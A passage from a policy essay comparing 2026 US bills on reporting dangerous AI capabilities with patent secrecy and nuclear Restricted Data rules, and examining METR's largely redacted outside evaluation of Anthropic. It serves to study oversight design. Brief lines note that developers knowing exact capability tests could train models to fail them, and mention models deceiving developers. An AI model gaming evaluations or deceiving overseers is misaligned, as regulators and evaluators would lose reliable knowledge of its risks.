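Several members of Congress introduced bills on the subject in the summer of 2026. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), from Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, is the closest to the 2024 proposal. Moran's office said in *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act* that the country had no clear, formal way to learn when something goes wrong with these models.

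Despite its title, the bill covers capabilities as well as incidents. The Commerce Department would decide which models could pose significant risks. If one of these models could materially help people attack important software or make weapons of mass destruction, its developer would have seven days to report this. Developers would also have to report some abilities to speed up AI research. The duty would apply whether or not the developer planned to release the model, so the bill would probably have covered the encryption findings of 2026. Fines could reach $2 million for each day of a violation.

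The seven days begin when the developer knows or reasonably believes that a reportable activity "has occurred". That date may be harder to establish for a capability than for a theft, because a capability can emerge gradually. If a model succeeded at an attack once in fifty tries in March and once in three in May, the company and the department could disagree in good faith about when the report was due. LegiScan's page on the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) shows that the bill is before a House committee and has no amendments.

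The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July, is closer to California's SB 53. Every three months, large developers would send the Commerce Department a confidential summary of the risks from using their models internally. The bill would close two gaps in the California law. It would count help with a "cyber weapon" as a catastrophic risk even when a person is directing the model, and it would require a company that blacks out part of a published safety document to send the department the full text.

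The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes similar confidential channels in an earlier discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. That draft also protected whistleblowers, but the FRONTIER Act does not. This is a serious omission, because a company's employees are most likely to know that it has failed to report something.

A third bill, the ATOMIC Act, draws directly on nuclear secrecy. The Energy Department would test models from developers that have invested at least $2 billion in AI over five years, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs (2026), and report its findings to Congress. According to Deseret News (2026), the bill's definition of an "AI nuclear incident" includes a model generating Restricted Data. Giving this work to the Energy Department makes sense because a company's testers generally cannot tell whether a model's answer about bomb design is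 correct, and if it is, they might break the Atomic Energy Act by passing it on.

Zhang and Henderson argue in *AI "Born Secret"?* that existing law may already go further. They think that if anyone can extract nuclear secrets from an open model, its weights might be Restricted Data. With a closed model, perhaps only the answers would be Restricted Data, because the owner can filter them. They add that a developer that had warned publicly about nuclear risks might struggle to deny that it had reason to believe its model could injure the United States.

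That reading relies heavily on Judge Warren's opinion in the *Progressive* case, which other courts need not follow. The reading would also penalize companies for being candid. Zhang and Henderson themselves doubt that restricting information is the right approach if ordinary people can get it from a model.

Other proposals are less strict. According to the Office of Rep. Deborah Ross, the AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act would set up a voluntary federal program for reporting weaknesses in models. The Federation of American Scientists has published a plan for a national hub to collect reports of incidents and dangerous capabilities. None of these proposals appears to copy the patent secrecy order.

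### How AI capabilities differ from inventions

Inventors usually know what their inventions do, and a patent application requires them to explain how the inventions work. An AI developer discovers what a model can do by testing it, and may miss capabilities it does not test for. A law that requires developers to report findings but not to run tests therefore rewards companies for testing less. This problem did not arise under either of the two older statutes.

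AI secrets also don't last as long. Union Carbide's 1964 estimates implied that secrecy might delay a foreign centrifuge plant by two or three years, but another AI developer may reach the same capability within months, as Anthropic and OpenAI did when they separately found flaws in encryption. And a model can become dangerous after its release, when someone trains it further or gives it better software tools, and no order can recover weights that people have already downloaded.

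Developers rarely patent AI capabilities, so the patent office would see few of them. The duty to report nuclear inventions under section 151 is a closer model because it depends on the subject of the work. But after 80 years, nobody outside the government can say how well people obey it.

A patent application puts the whole secret in one document, but a dangerous AI capability involves at least three pieces of information: the fact that a model can do something, the method of getting it to do so, and whatever it has produced, such as a working attack on a bank's software. An attacker gains most from the method and the output. Knowing only that the capability exists can encourage a rival, as George Stanford feared the hydrogen bomb article would, but it also gives defenders a reason to prepare. A government may need to know all three while having good reason to keep only the method and the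 output from the public.

The older record is a better guide to how officials behave. They asked for secrecy when in doubt and often did not check later whether it was still needed. Officials are no less likely to do the same with AI.

### What triggers a report, and who receives it

The US government has not released its current criteria for patent secrecy (Federation of American Scientists, 2018), while Japan publishes its list of sensitive fields. Developers need to know whether a rule applies to them, but if they know the exact test, they can train a model to fail it. Under a sensible compromise proposed in Tech Policy Press, officials would publish the level of computing power or capability that triggers a review but keep the detailed tests classified.

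Choosing a reporting threshold that tracks risk is difficult. *The Closing Window* (2026), which favors mandatory reporting, acknowledges that benchmarks often miss important capabilities and that scores are hard to translate into levels of risk. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) found that developers had mostly not specified the "tripwire" capabilities in their own safety policies. It recommends very cautious reporting thresholds until someone works out better ones.

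Reporting thresholds set low as a precaution bring in harmless material, as section 151 does. This over-reporting matters less when only a handful of companies build the most advanced models. The receiving office can discard reports it doesn't need, while a higher threshold could leave it unaware of a dangerous capability.

The agency that receives a report has to be able to understand it, and in 1935 the War Office could not understand Szilard's. OpenAI argues in its blueprint for a federal framework that the federal government has classified intelligence and weapons expertise that no private company can replicate. But the agency that best understands a hacking capability may also want to use it. China's industry ministry receives reports of software flaws and apparently has arrangements to share data with state hackers.

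Moran's bill would send reports to the Commerce Department, which could share them with intelligence agencies and would have to tell ten congressional leaders and committee chairs about each one. A civilian recipient with access to outside expertise seems the best available choice, though it means more people see the reports. Under the FRONTIER Act, any state attorney general could ask to receive reports, which could give spies dozens more offices to target.

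### Whether silence follows

Moran's bill would leave developers free to discuss what they report. The best argument for restricting them is that a company seeking prestige or a former employee might reveal dangerous details, such as a working attack on software that hospitals need six months to replace. But people cannot defend themselves against a danger they have not heard of, and American courts are suspicious of prior restraints. Studies by Gross and by de Rassenfosse and colleagues also suggest that secrecy orders reduced later invention. A ban that covered only methods and outputs would avoid much of that harm while still withholding what an attacker needs most.

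Someone has to decide when to impose restrictions. Technical staff have long decided this for patents, while only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can determine that private work is Restricted Data. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action against a dangerous model after consulting the Commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). It is easier to hold someone responsible when senior officials must act, but these officials all work for the same president.

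Admiral Inman wanted the government to go to court first. In the *Progressive* case, the judge blocked publication the day after the government asked, which partly answers the reasonable objection that a court might be too slow in an emergency.

Restricted Data stays secret until officials release it, and a patent secrecy order lasts a year but can be renewed. A ban on discussing an AI capability should probably last weeks or months, since a competitor may have developed the same capability by then. The strongest case for a longer ban is a capability that breaks encryption, which organizations can take years to replace. Renewals could cover such cases if officials had to show each time that repairs were unfinished and nobody else had published the method. Without that requirement, agencies could renew a ban out of habit, as they may do with patent secrecy orders.

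### Review and compensation

*Halpern* established that a court can hear a secret invention case in private, but agencies might still argue that judges can't assess an AI model and that every extra hearing risks a leak. A specialist panel with strict time limits, like the one the cryptography study group drafted in 1980, might be faster than a court. Publishing an annual count of reports, orders and appeals would reveal almost nothing to an enemy and would let outsiders notice if officials had stopped lifting orders.

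Filing a report costs a developer little, so there is no strong case for paying companies to do it. An order to keep quiet or hold back a model could cost far more. Inventors under secrecy orders can claim compensation, but they have rarely been able to prove what they would have sold. An AI company with millions of customers could prove its losses much more easily than Linick could, and the government might owe an enormous sum for even a short delay. Taxpayers could fairly object to paying a company for not selling something dangerous.

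The better argument for payment is that officials have little reason to lift an order that costs their agency nothing. A fixed daily payment from the agency's budget, starting after the first month, would give them a reason, even though it would be too small to cover a large company's losses. Fixing the amount would also avoid the need to estimate lost sales.

### Limits on government use

Moran's bill would bar any government from using a report to regulate the developer or take enforcement action against it, except to enforce the reporting duty itself. It would also bar courts from admitting the report as evidence against the developer. These protections should make developers more willing to test their models and report bad results.

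The bill also lets agencies use the information to "respond to, mitigate, or prevent" a risk to national security or public safety, which could leave developers with very little protection. If officials read a report and told the company to postpone a release, a court would have to decide whether they were responding to a risk or regulating the developer.

The bill does not stop an intelligence agency from using a reported capability to break into other people's computers. Security researchers asked European lawmakers for a similar ban in 2023 but did not get it. A total ban would go too far, because an agency should be able to use a report to recognize a foreign attack. Lawmakers could instead forbid agencies to exploit a weakness they learned about from a report until the owners of the affected systems had been warned. Agencies would lose some intelligence, but they would probably receive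 more reports.

### Foreign staff and allied states

Under a patent secrecy order, an applicant may not tell a foreigner who already knows the invention that the order exists. That would be unworkable in an AI company if the foreigner had run the test that revealed the dangerous capability. The clearances that the NSA reportedly considered for cryptography research in 2026 would cause a similar problem, because foreign employees could lose access to their own discoveries. Officials have reason to worry about these employees, since a foreign government can threaten their families at home. But an employee who loses access still remembers the project and can take a job abroad. A rule could let the people who made a discovery keep working on it and apply clearances only to newcomers.

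Allies run much of the same software as Americans, and some have their own AI developers. An AI agreement like NATO's on secret patent applications could give allied hospitals and banks early warning of weaknesses in that software. It would also give more spies a chance to steal the reports, and an allied intelligence agency might exploit a weakness before anyone repaired it. The 2024 proposal mentions sharing reports with the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of five English-speaking countries, but leaves the terms open.

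### One model under four rules

Suppose the government has set a hacking threshold that a model passes if it breaks into at least five of ten simulated company networks without human help. On March 1, an American company finds that one of its unreleased models breaks into seven. The company plans to release the model on June 1 and does not intend to patent anything.

A patent-style rule lets officials restrict what a company submits but does not require it to submit anything, so officials learn nothing if it doesn't. If the company later sought a patent on a new training technique, it would have to explain the technique but might never mention a test of its model's hacking ability. A secrecy order would then cover the technique but not the hacking ability.

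A nuclear-style rule makes the result secret as soon as the test ends. The company has 180 days to report it, so the deadline is August 28, almost three months after the planned release. In the meantime, neither the company nor an unaffiliated student who discovers the same thing may publish it, and the release itself might be illegal.

An incident rule like California's does not require a report here, because no incident has occurred. Moran's version also covers capabilities, so the company must report by March 8, and the Commerce Department must tell congressional leaders within 30 days of the report.

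| Rule | What the state learns | When | Who is silenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patent-style | Nothing, unless the company applies for a patent | After an application, if there is one | The applicant and anyone told of the order |
| Nuclear-style | A complete description of the discovery | By August 28 | Everyone who knows the result |
| Incident-style, as in California | Nothing, until the model causes serious harm or deceives its developer | Within 15 days of discovering the incident | Nobody |
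| Incident-style with capabilities, as in Moran's bill | What the model can do and the likely danger | By March 8 | Nobody |

Moran's rule gives defenders 85 days before the release. But if the company had waited until May 31 to run the test, the report would have been due on June 7, when customers already had the model. A reporting deadline therefore does little to ensure that defenders are warned before a release unless the law also specifies when companies must test.

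Now suppose a foreign company publishes an equally capable model on July 1. Under the nuclear-style rule, the American result stays secret until officials release it, even though anyone can try the foreign model. Under Moran's rule there is no ban to lift, but the American company could have published its attack methods on March 2.

### Outside evaluators

All of these rules depend on a company to describe its own model, but an outside evaluator could check the description. In 2026, for example, Anthropic gave "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything, because some information would help malicious people or was commercially sensitive.

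METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the study for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no money from Anthropic but used free access to the company's models. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and said that 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not be surprising.

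Readers could not check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some items were hard to describe without revealing them.

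Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a commercial reason, and also a safety reason if faster progress is dangerous. Outsiders can't tell how much each mattered. The Atomic Energy Commission had similarly mixed motives when it restricted centrifuge research while selling enriched uranium.

The access still revealed more than Anthropic's public documents had. In August the company had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document put the central estimate just under two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. The difference between "under two" and 1.97 is small, but it matters when a safety policy depends on the number. In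 its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought the company might already have crossed its own early warning threshold.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects to relying on this kind of private judgment because the science of how people might lose control of AI is at an early stage and companies do not make standardized claims that an auditor could verify. If the evidence stays hidden, other researchers cannot argue about it and develop better standards. The objection is strongest for questions like METR's, where specialists disagree about what the same data means, and weaker for a hacking test with a clear score.

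METR's arrangement was also voluntary, and its main product was a public report. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire government-licensed evaluators, who would report to the company and the Commerce Department simultaneously at least every six months. The evaluators would also have to describe any limits on what the company had let them see. The government could then read findings withheld from the public. The company would still choose and presumably pay the evaluator, so the evaluator's independence would depend heavily on the department's willingness to revoke licenses.

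Evaluators that hold several companies' secrets are also attractive targets for attackers. METR (2026) disclosed that in March someone stole a key that gave paid access to public models. In May attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. A small nonprofit may struggle to keep out the foreign intelligence services that target AI companies.
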